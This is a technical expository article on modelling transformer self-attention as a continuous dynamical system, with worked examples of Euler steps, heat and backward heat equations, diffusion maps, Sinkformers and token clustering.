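# Transformer self-attention as a discretised diffusion or continuous dynamical system

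## Attention layers, differential equations and diffusion

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, passes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, through a stack of layers that each change every vector a little. A token may represent a piece of a word or a patch of an image. Because each layer adds something to each token, the stack resembles a simulation of moving particles, where the tokens are the particles, the layers are time steps, and a differential equation describes the motion being approximated. In certain idealised limits, that equation is the heat equation, or the heat equation run backwards. Mathematicians can use this resemblance to prove theorems about very deep networks, but it involves assumptions that are easiest to see in the layer itself.

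### A transformer layer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built each layer from two parts, self-attention and a feed-forward block. Write x₁, …, xₙ for the tokens, each a list of d numbers (512 in their base model, which had six layers in its encoder). Training sets three matrices, which turn a token into a query Qxᵢ, a key Kxᵢ and a value Vxᵢ. The inner product ⟨Qxᵢ, Kxⱼ⟩ scores how well token j matches what token i's query picks out. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

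Aᵢⱼ = exp(β⟨Qxᵢ, Kxⱼ⟩) / Σₖ exp(β⟨Qxᵢ, Kxₖ⟩)

These weights form an n × n table called the attention matrix. The factor β, called the inverse temperature as in statistical physics, sets how selective the weights are. With two tokens whose scores are 1 and 0, β = 1 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while β = 10 puts almost all the weight on the first. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by the square root of the dimension of the query vectors because they suspected that large inner products push the softmax into a region where its gradients are almost zero.

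Attention averages the values with these weights, and the layer adds the average to the token:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

A residual update adds a layer's output to its input, whereas older networks replaced the input with the output. The feed-forward block follows with a second residual update, xᵢ ← xᵢ + W₂σ(W₁xᵢ + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry. This block treats every token separately, so tokens influence one another only through attention. Working models run several attention computations, called heads, in parallel and combine the results. The original Transformer used eight. Models that generate text also use a causal mask, which sets the attention weight of every later token to zero.

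The last ingredient is normalisation, which rescales a token to a standard length. If F stands for either block and LN for the normalisation, the original design, Post-LN, is x ← LN(x + F(x)), and Pre-LN is x ← x + F(LN(x)). Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, name GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA as Pre-LN models and attribute the switch to the instability of Post-LN training at scale. A newer variant, Peri-LN, normalises both the input and the output of F; *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 among its users. Post-LN returns every token to a sphere after each update, up to a learned rescaling of the axes. Pre-LN does not normalise the running sum, so its length can grow from layer to layer. Much of the theory assumes that tokens stay on the sphere, but in most current language models they do not. Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field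 Dynamics of Transformers*, argues that the common schemes all lead to the same clustering of tokens at different speeds, but this result is for simplified models.

### Differential equations and the Euler step

An ordinary differential equation, or ODE, gives the velocity of a point at each place and time: dx/dt = f(x, t). A starting position then fixes the whole path, provided f is reasonably smooth. Few such equations have solutions that anyone can write down, so computers approximate them. Euler's method, the simplest, computes the velocity at the current position and moves in a straight line for a short time h:

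x(t + h) ≈ x(t) + h f(x(t), t)

If dx/dt = −x and x starts at 1, the exact value at time 1 is 0.368. Euler's method gives 0 with one step of length 1, 0.25 with two equal steps, 0.316 with four and 0.349 with ten. If the steps are too long, the sequence can diverge. With step length h = 3 it runs 1, −2, 4, −8, although the true solution decays to zero. Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, brought the textbook condition for preventing this growth into deep learning. It requires |1 + hλ| ≤ 1 for every eigenvalue λ of the matrix of derivatives of the right-hand side f, which in this example means h ≤ 2.

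The residual update x ← x + F(x) is an Euler step with step size h = 1 and velocity f = F, or equally one with h = 0.01 and f = 100F. The comparison is so easy to make because nothing in the network fixes h. In *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2019) defined the attention block's output as a step size times a velocity, did the same for the feed-forward block, and concluded that a transformer is a numerical solver for the resulting equation. Numerical analysts call this alternation of blocks Lie–Trotter splitting, in which a solver advances the state using one part of the velocity, then the other.

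All of this also holds for a residual network with random weights. The comparison is informative only when F is small, so that the velocity hardly changes during a step, and when neighbouring layers have similar weights, so that the layers sample one smooth f(x, t). *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) bounds the distance between a residual network and its ODE, and shows that this bound is tight and need not shrink as layers are added if their functions do not vary smoothly with depth. A network can still perform well when it solves the ODE poorly. Weinan E already noted in *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems* (2017) that numerical accuracy is not the main concern, because the aim is to represent data.

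### From a list of tokens to a density

Applied to attention alone, the passage from steps to continuous time gives

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, studied this system with Q, K and V held constant in time, and noted that the matching discrete step has length 1 in practice. When V is the identity matrix, the weighted average of the other tokens is added to each token rather than pulling the token towards it, and token lengths typically grow exponentially. Dividing out that growth gives rescaled tokens zᵢ = e⁻ᵗxᵢ, which are attracted towards an average according to dzᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(zⱼ − zᵢ). The weights still depend on the original, growing tokens, so attention between the rescaled tokens becomes more selective over time. *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (2023), by the same four mathematicians,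 instead obtains the attraction by projecting each velocity onto the surface of the unit sphere as an idealised normalisation.

Reordering the tokens reorders the outputs and changes nothing else, since information about position sits inside the vectors. The order can therefore go, and a distribution of points can stand in for the list. For very many tokens a smooth token density ρ(x, t) describes the distribution, and the continuity equation governs it:

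∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρv) = 0

In words, the density at a place rises when more tokens flow in than flow out. It is bookkeeping for anything that moves without appearing or disappearing. Attention enters through the velocity, which is an average over the density itself:

v(x) = ∫ exp(β⟨Qx, Ky⟩) V y ρ(y) dy / ∫ exp(β⟨Qx, Ky⟩) ρ(y) dy

*Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) calls the combination the transformer PDE (a partial differential equation, which involves rates of change in space as well as time). The equation holds exactly for a finite sequence, where ρ consists of n spikes. The smooth version requires the mean-field limit, in which the number of tokens goes to infinity. *Nonlocal Mean-Field Control and Layer-Decoupled Training for Transformers* (2026) studies that limit and identifies the denominator as the difference between attention and classical particle systems.

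The equation leaves out much of the real attention layer. *SympFormer* (2026) explicitly sets aside the causal mask, layer normalisation, the usual scaling of scores, the output projection and multiple heads before writing down the same equation. Omitting the mask is awkward for language models, because the mask makes a token's velocity depend on its place in the sequence, so a single density no longer determines the motion.

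### The heat equation on a line of points

The heat equation, ∂u/∂t = Δu, describes spreading, which the continuity equation does not imply by itself. The Laplacian Δ adds up the second derivatives of u, so it measures how far the values of u around a point lie, on average, above or below the value at that point. It is negative at a peak and positive in a dip, so peaks sink and dips fill.

Seven points lie in a row, with the value 16 at the middle one and 0 at the others. At each step, a point's new value is half its current value plus a quarter of each neighbour's.

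| Step | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 5 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The total stays at 16 while the bump flattens. As a residual update, the rule is uᵢ ← uᵢ + ¼(uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁). The term in brackets is the Laplacian on a grid, so each row of the table is one Euler step of the heat equation with h = ¼. The weights ½, ¼ and ¼ are positive and sum to one, like the entries in a row of an attention matrix.

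If the factor is 1 instead of ¼, the middle of the row becomes 16, −16, 16 after one step and 16, −32, 48, −32, 16 after two, which is the Euler instability again. If the factor is −¼, the first step gives −4, 24, −4. The negative sign turns the update into a step of the backward heat equation, ∂u/∂t = −Δu, which sharpens peaks and magnifies every small ripple. The finest ripples grow fastest.

### Diffusing values and moving points

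In the table, the points stay fixed while the numbers on them change, whereas tokens in a transformer change position. Much confusion in this literature comes from switching between these two descriptions, and a second small example shows how much the difference matters.

Six tokens start on a line at 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8. At each step, every token moves halfway to the mean position of all tokens within distance 2, including itself. This is a crude form of attention with equal weights inside a window. After one step the tokens are at 0.5, 1, 1.5, 6.5, 7 and 7.5. After two steps they are at 0.75, 1, 1.25, 6.75, 7 and 7.25.

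If those numbers are values at six fixed places in a sequence, the values within each group have grown more alike. This is ordinary smoothing, as in the table, and amounts to forward diffusion of the values. The same numbers can also be treated as a cloud of points, whose histogram has changed from two broad heaps to two narrow ones. The density has sharpened, as it does under the backward heat equation, so the same computation has also produced something like backward diffusion of the density.

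If tokens move towards crowded regions with velocity v = ∇log ρ = ∇ρ/ρ, then ρv = ∇ρ and the continuity equation becomes the backward heat equation, ∂ρ/∂t = −Δρ. Reversing the velocity gives the forward heat equation, ∂ρ/∂t = Δρ. Attention produces such velocities only when it averages over a very small neighbourhood, and the query, key and value matrices determine their sign. In *Sinkformers*, Sander, Ablin and colleagues (2021) obtained the forward equation for a modified attention whose value matrix is the negative of its query–key product, which makes tokens repel one another. Rigollet's identity matrices make tokens attract one another, and the formal limit is the backward equation.

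Over-smoothing, the tendency of tokens to become nearly identical with depth, corresponds to forward diffusion of values or to backward diffusion of the density. The implications of calling attention "a heat equation" for over-smoothing therefore depend on whether the equation describes the values or the density. E's short paper already includes both an image, treated as a function over fixed space and updated by a nonlocal average, and a crowd of interacting agents with an evolving density. In the equation for the agents, the Laplacian comes from random noise added to each agent's motion, the usual source of diffusion in physics. The attention update above has no noise, so any Laplacian must come from how the velocity depends on the density.

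Lu and colleagues use "diffusion" in yet another sense, to mean any influence of other particles on a given particle, and they call whatever a particle does on its own "convection". Attention is therefore diffusion by definition, even when it pulls tokens together. *Redesigning the Transformer Architecture with Insights from Multi-particle Dynamical Systems* (2021) uses the same terms, and neither paper should count as evidence that attention follows a heat equation.

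### A short history

The ODE view began with residual networks for images. E's proposal and Haber and Ruthotto's stability analysis both date from 2017. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) replaced a stack of six residual blocks with an ODE solver. The resulting network had about a third of the parameters and reached an error of 0.42% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, compared with 0.41% for the residual network. This showed that a network designed as an ODE can work. *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (2020) tested whether ordinary residual networks also behave like ODEs, by checking whether they act as an Euler integrator should when they learn a known equation.

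Lu and colleagues applied the idea to transformers in 2019 and used it to propose a layer with half a feed-forward step on either side of attention. Sander and colleagues made the connection to the heat equation in 2021. From 2023, Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet developed a mathematical research programme that treats tokens as interacting particles, with links to models of opinion formation and to mean-shift, an older clustering algorithm that moves points towards regions of higher density. Their central finding is that tokens cluster into tight groups. Later work has loosened the assumptions on the matrices. For example, *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which tokens shrink to zero or diverge to infinity, and compares these conditions with trained models.

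### What the evidence has to settle

The approximation is valid only if several conditions hold. The steps must be short, neighbouring layers must be similar, and there must be enough tokens for a density to describe them. For a heat equation, attention must also be narrow, yet wide enough to take in many tokens. Sander and colleagues justify the limit of infinite depth by pointing out that GPT-3 has 96 layers, but whether 96 steps are enough depends on the equation.

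Adding layers to a transformer can mean taking shorter steps towards the same final time, which is the depth limit, or taking more steps of the same length, which extends the final time. Theorems about convergence to an ODE concern the first case, while theorems about eventual clustering concern the second. A trained network has a fixed number of layers, so determining which kind of theorem describes it, if either does, requires measurement.

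The differential equation competes with a simpler explanation of stability. Chen and Wei use the chain rule, without a continuous limit, to estimate that each Post-LN update shrinks the training signal along the residual path by a factor of about √2, or 2⁵⁰ over a hundred updates. An ODE-based explanation should predict something that this calculation doesn't.

Over-smoothing can be tested by measuring whether token representations in trained models become more similar with depth, and whether they do so at the rate and in the pattern the equations predict. Feed-forward blocks and weights that differ between layers could slow or prevent this collapse, but the simplest equations omit them.

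## Deriving drift and diffusion from one attention layer

A function's weighted average over a small neighbourhood can differ from its value at the centre because the function curves or because the points are denser on one side. Both effects are proportional to ε, the squared width of the neighbourhood, and a short calculation separates them.

### Averaging over a small neighbourhood

Suppose the tokens have density ρ in d-dimensional space, and let f be a smooth function that assigns a number to each position. With weights that fall off with distance as a Gaussian bell curve, the average around x is

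Af(x) = ∫ exp(−|x−y|²/2ε) f(y) ρ(y) dy / ∫ exp(−|x−y|²/2ε) ρ(y) dy

A transformer scores tokens by inner products instead of distances. The two are equivalent for tokens on a sphere, but the derivation is easier to follow in flat space.

The numerator and the denominator are integrals of the same kind, with g = fρ in the first and g = ρ in the second. Substituting y = x + √ε z turns the weight into a standard bell curve in z, and Taylor's formula gives

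g(x + √ε z) = g(x) + √ε z·∇g(x) + (ε/2) Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼg(x) + …

Averaging over the bell curve removes the first-order term, because z and −z are equally likely. In the second-order term, zᵢzⱼ averages to one when i = j and to zero otherwise, which leaves the Laplacian. Smoothing therefore replaces g by g + (ε/2)Δg, apart from a constant factor that cancels in the quotient. Nadler, Lafon and colleagues (2008) use the same formula for the density alone in *Diffusion Maps, Spectral Clustering and Reaction Coordinates of Dynamical Systems*, where an estimate of ρ made with this kernel equals ρ + (ε/2)Δρ plus smaller terms.

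The quotient is then

Af ≈ [fρ + (ε/2)Δ(fρ)] / [ρ + (ε/2)Δρ] ≈ f + (ε/2)[Δ(fρ) − fΔρ]/ρ

By the product rule, Δ(fρ) = ρΔf + 2∇f·∇ρ + fΔρ. The two copies of fΔρ cancel, and ∇ρ/ρ is the gradient of log ρ, so

Af = f + ε(½Δf + ∇f·∇log ρ) + smaller terms

Sander and colleagues use the same approach in their proof for softmax attention. The heat term, ½Δf, is present even when the tokens are evenly spread. Uneven spacing adds the drift term, ∇f·∇log ρ, which shifts the average towards the values that f takes where tokens are dense.

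For example, let ρ be the standard normal density on a line, f(y) = y² and ε = 0.1. At x = 0 the slope of ρ is zero, so only the heat term contributes. The formula gives 0.1, and the exact average is 0.091. At x = 1 the heat term adds 0.1 to f(1) = 1, but the drift term subtracts 0.2 because more of the nearby tokens lie on the side closer to zero, where y² is smaller. The formula gives 0.9, and the exact average is 0.917.

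### How the normalisation sets the drift

This expansion predates transformers and comes from diffusion maps, a data analysis method in which a random walker jumps between data points and the slow modes of the walk provide coordinates for the data. The jump probabilities are the weights above, with each row summing to one, so they effectively form an attention matrix. Nadler, Lafon and colleagues derive the generator of the walk, the limit of (Af − f)/ε as ε goes to zero, in *Diffusion Maps, Spectral Clustering and Eigenfunctions of Fokker-Planck Operators*. They write it as Δf − 2∇f·∇U with U = −log ρ, which is twice the expression in brackets above because they drop an overall factor of ½. They treat ε as both the squared radius of the neighbourhood and the time one jump takes. They let the number of points go to infinity before shrinking ε, because with finitely many points a very small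 neighbourhood would be empty.

The softmax normalises only the rows. Diffusion maps allow an extra step beforehand, which divides the weight between x and y by the estimated densities at both points, each raised to a power α. The factor that belongs to x cancels when the row is normalised, but the factor that belongs to y remains. In the limit, the average behaves as if the density were ρ to the power 1−α, and the generator becomes

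½Δf + (1−α)∇f·∇log ρ

*Computing committors in collective variables via Mahalanobis diffusion maps* (2021) gives an equivalent formula with the factor ½ in place. Softmax attention with Gaussian weights is the case α = 0, where the density has its full effect. According to *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction with Diffusion Maps in Practice* (2026), α = ½ yields the diffusion of a particle in the potential U, and α = 1 leaves only the Laplacian. In the long run, the walker visits all regions equally when α = 1, in proportion to ρ when α = ½, and in proportion to ρ² when α = 0. Candanedo (2026), in *Attention Geometry*, obtains the squared density for row-normalised Gaussian attention and notes that the α = 1 correction removes the drift.

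The best α depends on the purpose. *Ordered Diffusion Kernels* (2026) recommends α = 1 for reconstructing the underlying dynamics from data, but says a drift towards the core may help when the data contain many outliers. Transformers use α = 0 because of how the softmax is built, and nothing in the architecture gives a reason to prefer the resulting drift.

The Sinkformer, Sander and colleagues' modified transformer, uses Sinkhorn's algorithm to normalise rows and columns alternately until every row and column sums to one. Marshall and Coifman (2017), in *Manifold learning with bi-stochastic kernels*, found the generator for this case. The normalisation divides each weight by the same function evaluated at x and at y, and this function behaves like the square root of the density. For the Gaussian weights used here, the generator is ½Δf + ½∇f·∇log ρ, so the drift is half that of the softmax,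 as with α = ½.

### Averaging the tokens themselves

An attention layer averages the token vectors, so f(y) = y, one coordinate at a time. A coordinate is a linear function, which has no curvature, and the heat term vanishes. The gradient of the i-th coordinate picks out the i-th component of ∇log ρ, and the average becomes

x + ε∇log ρ(x) + smaller terms

Replacing a token by this average moves it towards denser regions, where log ρ is higher. This drift produces the Laplacian that later appears in the density equation, because the heat term has dropped out.

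An exact version of the formula holds for any ε and any number of tokens. Differentiating exp(−|x−xⱼ|²/2ε) with respect to x multiplies it by (xⱼ−x)/ε. Summing over the tokens and dividing by the total weight gives

Σⱼ Aⱼxⱼ − x = ε∇log Σⱼ exp(−|x−xⱼ|²/2ε)

The sum on the right is, up to a constant, an estimate of the token density that puts a small Gaussian bump on each token. So the average always lies uphill from x on this smoothed density. The expansion only replaces the smoothed density with ρ, which is accurate when ρ changes little across the width of a bump.

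The identity is the basis of mean-shift clustering, in which each point repeatedly moves to the weighted mean of the points around it until it reaches a peak of the estimated density. Points that reach the same peak form a cluster. *FLSL* (2023), a method for training vision models, writes the mean-shift update as an attention function and describes self-attention as a generalised mean-shift. In the simplest version, the density estimate stays fixed while the points move. A transformer recomputes its weights from the moved tokens at every layer, which corresponds to a variant called blurring mean-shift. Rigollet shows that, for points on a sphere with a Gaussian kernel, the continuous-time form of this variant is identical to the simplified attention dynamics.

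*Information-Maximization Clustering based on Squared-Loss Mutual Information* (2011) dates blurring mean-shift to Fukunaga and Hostetler in 1975. It also lists a drawback that Cheng analysed in 1995: all the points eventually converge to one, so the user needs a stopping rule. In this special case, then, the clustering of tokens under repeated attention is a known property of an algorithm about forty years older than the transformer.

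The heat term reappears when the scores depend on only part of each token. In a layer with several heads, each head typically scores tokens by a projection p onto fewer dimensions than the token has. Tokens with similar p may differ widely in their other coordinates, and attention averages those coordinates too. In the expansion, f(p) is then the mean value vector of the tokens that share the projection p, and it may curve in any way. To leading order, the head outputs this mean regardless of the token's other coordinates, and the curvature of f and the drift add only smaller corrections. The formula x + ε∇log ρ therefore holds only if the scores distinguish tokens in every direction.

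### The sign of the value matrix

To get an equation for the density from the drift, we treat each layer as a time step of length ε. At ε = 0.1, one unit of time is ten layers. A token that moves by ε∇log ρ in one layer has velocity ∇log ρ, which yields the backward heat equation.

The value matrix V multiplies the average, so the output is Vx + εV∇log ρ. If the leading term Vx is set aside for the moment, the velocity is V∇log ρ and the continuity equation becomes

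∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(V∇ρ) = −Σᵢⱼ Vᵢⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼρ

This is the backward heat equation when V is the identity matrix and the forward heat equation when V is minus the identity. A symmetric V sharpens the density along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues and spreads it along those with negative ones. If V is antisymmetric (Vᵢⱼ = −Vⱼᵢ), the sum vanishes because the second derivatives are symmetric in i and j, and tokens circulate along the contours of the density without changing it. For a general V, only the symmetric part affects the density in this limit.

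The velocity also depends on the query and key matrices. Let M = QᵀK be the matrix that determines the scores, and suppose it is symmetric with only positive eigenvalues. The Gaussian window then has squared width ε/m along each eigenvector of M with eigenvalue m, and the velocity becomes VM⁻¹∇log ρ. Sander and colleagues choose V = −M, which makes the velocity −∇log ρ and produces the forward equation. The sign of V relative to M therefore determines whether the tokens cluster or spread. If M has a negative eigenvalue, the weights grow with distance along the corresponding eigenvector and attention is no longer local.

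### Inner products and distances

The derivation used distances, and the link to inner products is the identity |x−y|² = |x|² + |y|² − 2⟨x,y⟩. It splits a dot-product weight into three factors:

exp(β⟨x,y⟩) = exp(−β|x−y|²/2) · exp(β|x|²/2) · exp(β|y|²/2)

The middle factor is the same for every token in a row and cancels in the softmax. The last factor cancels only if all the tokens being averaged have the same length. On the unit sphere they do, so dot-product attention equals Gaussian attention with ε = 1/β. When lengths differ, dot-product attention gives longer tokens extra weight. At β = 10, a token of length 1.1 gains a factor of 2.9 over one of length 1. At β = 100 the factor is about 36,000, so narrowing the window strengthens the bias towards long tokens.

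For this reason, Sander and colleagues replace the scores with squared distances, as in the existing L2 attention variant, before expanding the softmax version. They note that with dot products the kernel does not always have a limit as ε goes to zero. The Sinkformer does not need this change, because normalising the columns absorbs the factor that depends on y.

In many models, layer normalisation puts the tokens on a sphere, since even Pre-LN computes attention from tokens of standard length. Learned query and key matrices still shift the window. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for tokens on the sphere the weights always have the Gaussian form, but are centred on the direction of KᵀQx, with the inverse temperature multiplied by the length of that vector. Unless KᵀQ is a positive multiple of the identity, most tokens respond to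 the density away from their own position, and the window's width varies from token to token. The velocity is then no longer the gradient of log ρ at x that the heat equation requires.

### Removing the leading term

Mean-shift replaces x by its local average, whereas a transformer adds the average to x. With V equal to the identity, a layer without normalisation therefore produces

2x + ε∇log ρ(x)

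With ε = 0.01, this doubles the token and moves it by a hundredth of the gradient. The doubling is the exponential growth in token length mentioned earlier, and it does not depend on the other tokens. *Deja Vu* (2023), a paper on faster inference, points out in an appendix that the mean-shift output already contains x, and suggests that attention with a residual connection may model only the change in x. Plain averaging does not do this, so the weights would have to learn to cancel the copy of x.

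Theorists explicitly remove the leading term. Sander and colleagues divide the attention output by ε and subtract Vx/ε before taking the limit, and Qu, Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractional neural attention for efficient multiscale sequence processing*, recentre the velocity in the same way. For the Sinkformer, this means averaging V(xⱼ − xᵢ) instead of Vxⱼ, which ordinary transformers do not do. The forward heat equation in flat space is derived from this altered layer.

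On the sphere, normalisation can do the same job. The calculation changes slightly there, because a coordinate is not a linear function on a curved surface. Its Laplacian on the unit sphere in d dimensions is −(d−1) times the coordinate itself, so the heat term survives. Bruno and colleagues obtain for the average

x + (1/β)(∇log ρ − ½(d−1)x)

where the gradient runs along the surface. The extra term points straight inwards, as expected, since the mean of points on a curved cap lies below the cap. Rescaling the result to unit length removes both this term and the leading x, and leaves x + (1/β)∇log ρ to first order. That is an Euler step of the backward heat equation on the sphere.

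In a Post-LN layer, the residual connection halves the step. The layer normalises the sum of x and the average, which is about 2x + (1/β)∇log ρ in the relevant directions, so the token moves by (1/2β)∇log ρ. Bruno and colleagues' result covers this case because it allows any fixed multiple of the displacement. In a Pre-LN model, the running sum keeps its length r, and Rigollet shows that a token's direction then changes more slowly by a factor of r. Tokens of different lengths therefore move at different speeds, and the density of directions alone no longer determines how the tokens move.

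Normalisation removes the leading term only where Vx is parallel to x, which holds at every x only if V is a multiple of the identity. Otherwise Vx has a component along the surface that does not shrink with ε, and for small ε this component is larger than the density drift by a factor of order 1/ε. Each token then mainly follows a linear flow determined by V, regardless of where the other tokens are. A trained layer would therefore follow a heat equation only if KᵀQ and V were both close to multiples of the identity, or if the feed-forward block cancelled the leading term.

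Setting the value matrix to minus the identity should give forward diffusion, but it causes a separate problem in a Post-LN layer with a step size of one. The leading term of the attention output, −x, cancels the residual x and leaves a vector whose length is proportional to 1/β. Normalisation rescales this vector to unit length, so the token can move a long way in one layer. Forward diffusion on the sphere requires multiplying the attention output by a step size below one, so that part of x remains.

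### A Gaussian cloud of tokens

For a Gaussian density the average has a closed form, as *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (2025) notes for both softmax and L2 attention, and the approximation is easy to check. Let the tokens on a line have the standard normal density ρ = N(0,1), for which ∇log ρ = −x. Multiplying ρ(y) by the Gaussian window around x gives another Gaussian, with mean

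x/(1+ε)

The expansion predicts an average of x − εx = (1−ε)x. At ε = 0.1 this is 0.9x, and the exact average is 0.909x. If every token moves to its average, the variance of the tokens falls from 1 to 0.826. The backward heat equation lowers the variance by 2ε per layer, which gives 0.8.

The results for the other normalisations match their generators. With α = 1 the average at ε = 0.1 is 0.991x, so the tokens barely move. Sinkhorn normalisation gives 0.951x, close to the 0.95x that follows from half the softmax drift. Sander and colleagues state the Sinkformer's limit with the full drift ∇log ρ because they take the prefactor in Marshall and Coifman's theorem to be one. For this kernel it is one half, as this example shows, so the density follows ∂ρ/∂t = ½Δρ, which is their heat equation at half the speed.

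The agreement after one layer does not last equally well in the attracting and repelling cases. The table shows the variance through five layers at ε = 0.1, with the leading term removed. Each token moves to its average in the attracting case and the same distance in the opposite direction in the repelling case.

| Layers | Attracting, exact | Backward heat equation | Repelling, exact | Forward heat equation |
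|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.826 | 0.8 | 1.190 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.658 | 0.6 | 1.382 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.496 | 0.4 | 1.575 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.343 | 0.2 | 1.768 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.206 | 0 | 1.963 | 2.0 |

The expansion assumes that the window is narrow compared with the cloud. Repulsion widens the cloud, so the assumption holds better with every layer, and after five layers the error is 2%. Attraction shrinks the cloud while the window keeps its width, so the assumption holds less well with every layer. Under the backward heat equation, all the tokens have collapsed to a point by the fifth layer, and there is no solution beyond that time. The actual cloud still has a fifth of its original variance at that layer, so the equation describes the start of clustering better than its end.

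The approximation fails when the window is wide. At ε = 1 the exact average is 0.5x, whereas the expansion gives 0. The true variance after one layer is 0.25, but the backward heat equation gives 1 − 2 = −1, which is impossible for a variance.

Dot-product weights behave differently again because these tokens do not lie on a sphere. The product of exp(βxy) and the normal density is a Gaussian in y with mean βx and variance 1. Attention therefore multiplies each token by β, in agreement with *Attention-based PCA* (2026), which shows that softmax attention over infinitely many Gaussian tokens is a linear operator. This is not a local average, because the spread of the contributing tokens stays the same however large β becomes, and their mean can be far from x. At β = 10, the output for a token at 1 is 10, far outside the region where tokens are common. A million tokens drawn from this density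 would typically not produce that output, because the largest would be about 4.9 and no weighted average can exceed it.

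## Theorems that turn attention into a heat or porous-medium equation

Expanding one attention layer gives the velocity of every token for a given density. Over many layers, small errors in that velocity can grow, so the density need not follow the matching differential equation. The theorems that connect attention to the heat equation mostly establish only the velocity. Stronger theorems prove that the whole evolution of the density converges, for a limit in which tokens do not interact and for a version of attention without the softmax denominator.

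### Sinkhorn normalisation and the forward heat equation

In the Sinkformer, the first step of Sinkhorn's algorithm is the ordinary softmax. Sander and colleagues found that three to five steps usually bring all row and column sums close to one. Each token then receives about as much total attention as it gives.

The theorem assumes that M = QᵀK is symmetric and positive semi-definite, that V = −M, and that the token density has three continuous derivatives and vanishes outside a bounded region. After the usual rescaling by ε and subtraction of the leading term, the velocity converges in mean square to −∇log ρ as ε goes to zero, which gives the forward heat equation.

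Sinkhorn normalisation gives the same result for inner products and squared distances, so the proof can use Gaussian weights. With M = A², these weights are isotropic in the coordinate Ax. Marshall and Coifman's theorem then gives the drift, and changing back to the original coordinates gives the velocity VM⁻¹∇log ρ, which equals −∇log ρ when V = −M. As the Gaussian example showed, the correct velocity is half this, so the heat equation also runs at half the speed.

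The last step inverts M, so the proof requires M to be positive definite, a slightly stronger condition than the theorem states. An ordinary attention head fails this condition because its queries and keys have fewer dimensions than the tokens, which makes M singular. The theorem also computes the limiting velocity of a given density. It does not bound the distance between a density evolving under attention and one evolving under the heat equation.

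Sander and colleagues motivated the new normalisation with measurements on three small transformers, for images, translation and 3D shapes. Most column sums of the softmax attention matrices moved close to one during training. If all of them equalled one, Sinkhorn's algorithm would change nothing. The theorem would then also hold for softmax attention, provided that M was symmetric and equal to −V, which column sums cannot show.

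Causal masks rule out this route to the heat equation. The first token can attend only to itself, with a weight of one. Each column of the attention matrix must also sum to one, so no later token can attend to the first. The same argument then applies to the second token and each one after it, so every token attends only to itself. In their translation model, Sander and colleagues applied Sinkhorn's algorithm only to the encoder because the decoder has a causal mask.

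### Softmax with distance-based scores

For the softmax, Sander and colleagues keep V = −M, assume that Q and K are invertible square matrices, and score tokens by −½|Qx − Ky|². A narrow window then selects the tokens for which Ky is close to Qx. These lie near Bx, where B = K⁻¹Q. After subtraction of the leading term, which is now −QᵀQx/ε, the limiting velocity is minus the gradient of log ρ(Bx) with respect to x, and the density follows

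∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ(x) ∇[log ρ(Bx)])

This equation is nonlocal because the motion of a token at x depends on the density at Bx. It is also nonlinear, since ρ(x) no longer cancels the density in the denominator of the gradient.

Suppose that K is the identity and Q doubles every vector. The velocity of a token at 1 then depends on the density around 2. For a standard normal density on a line, log ρ(2x) is −2x² plus a constant, so the velocity is 4x, whereas the heat equation gives x. Sinkhorn's algorithm depends on Q and K only through M and still gives a heat equation in this case.

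When Q = K, B is the identity and the softmax limit is the ordinary heat equation. Row normalisation alone therefore does not prevent a heat limit, although Sander and colleagues present the two equations as a contrast between normalisations. The two equations differ when queries and keys transform the tokens differently.

### Attention as steepest descent

Many results about the heat equation come from viewing it as a gradient flow, which lowers an energy as fast as possible. For a density, "as fast as possible" requires a price for moving mass. In Wasserstein geometry, the price of a small displacement is the mass moved times the squared distance. If F is an energy, its first variation δF/δρ at x is the rate at which F rises when a little mass arrives at x. Steepest descent then moves tokens with velocity

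v = −∇(δF/δρ)

The energy ∫ρ log ρ, which is minus the entropy, has first variation log ρ + 1. The velocity is therefore −∇log ρ, and the gradient flow is the heat equation. An energy that can only fall helps in studying deep stacks because it rules out cycles and identifies possible end states.

Sander and colleagues prove that continuous-time Sinkhorn attention is a Wasserstein gradient flow whenever M is symmetric and V = −M. Its weights have the form

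exp(⟨Qx, Ky⟩ + f(x) + f(y))

where a single function f does the normalising for both rows and columns. The energy is −∫fρ. Its first variation turns out to be −f, up to a constant, and the attention velocity is exactly ∇f. This result holds for any ε and any number of tokens, so it is much less fragile than the heat limit.

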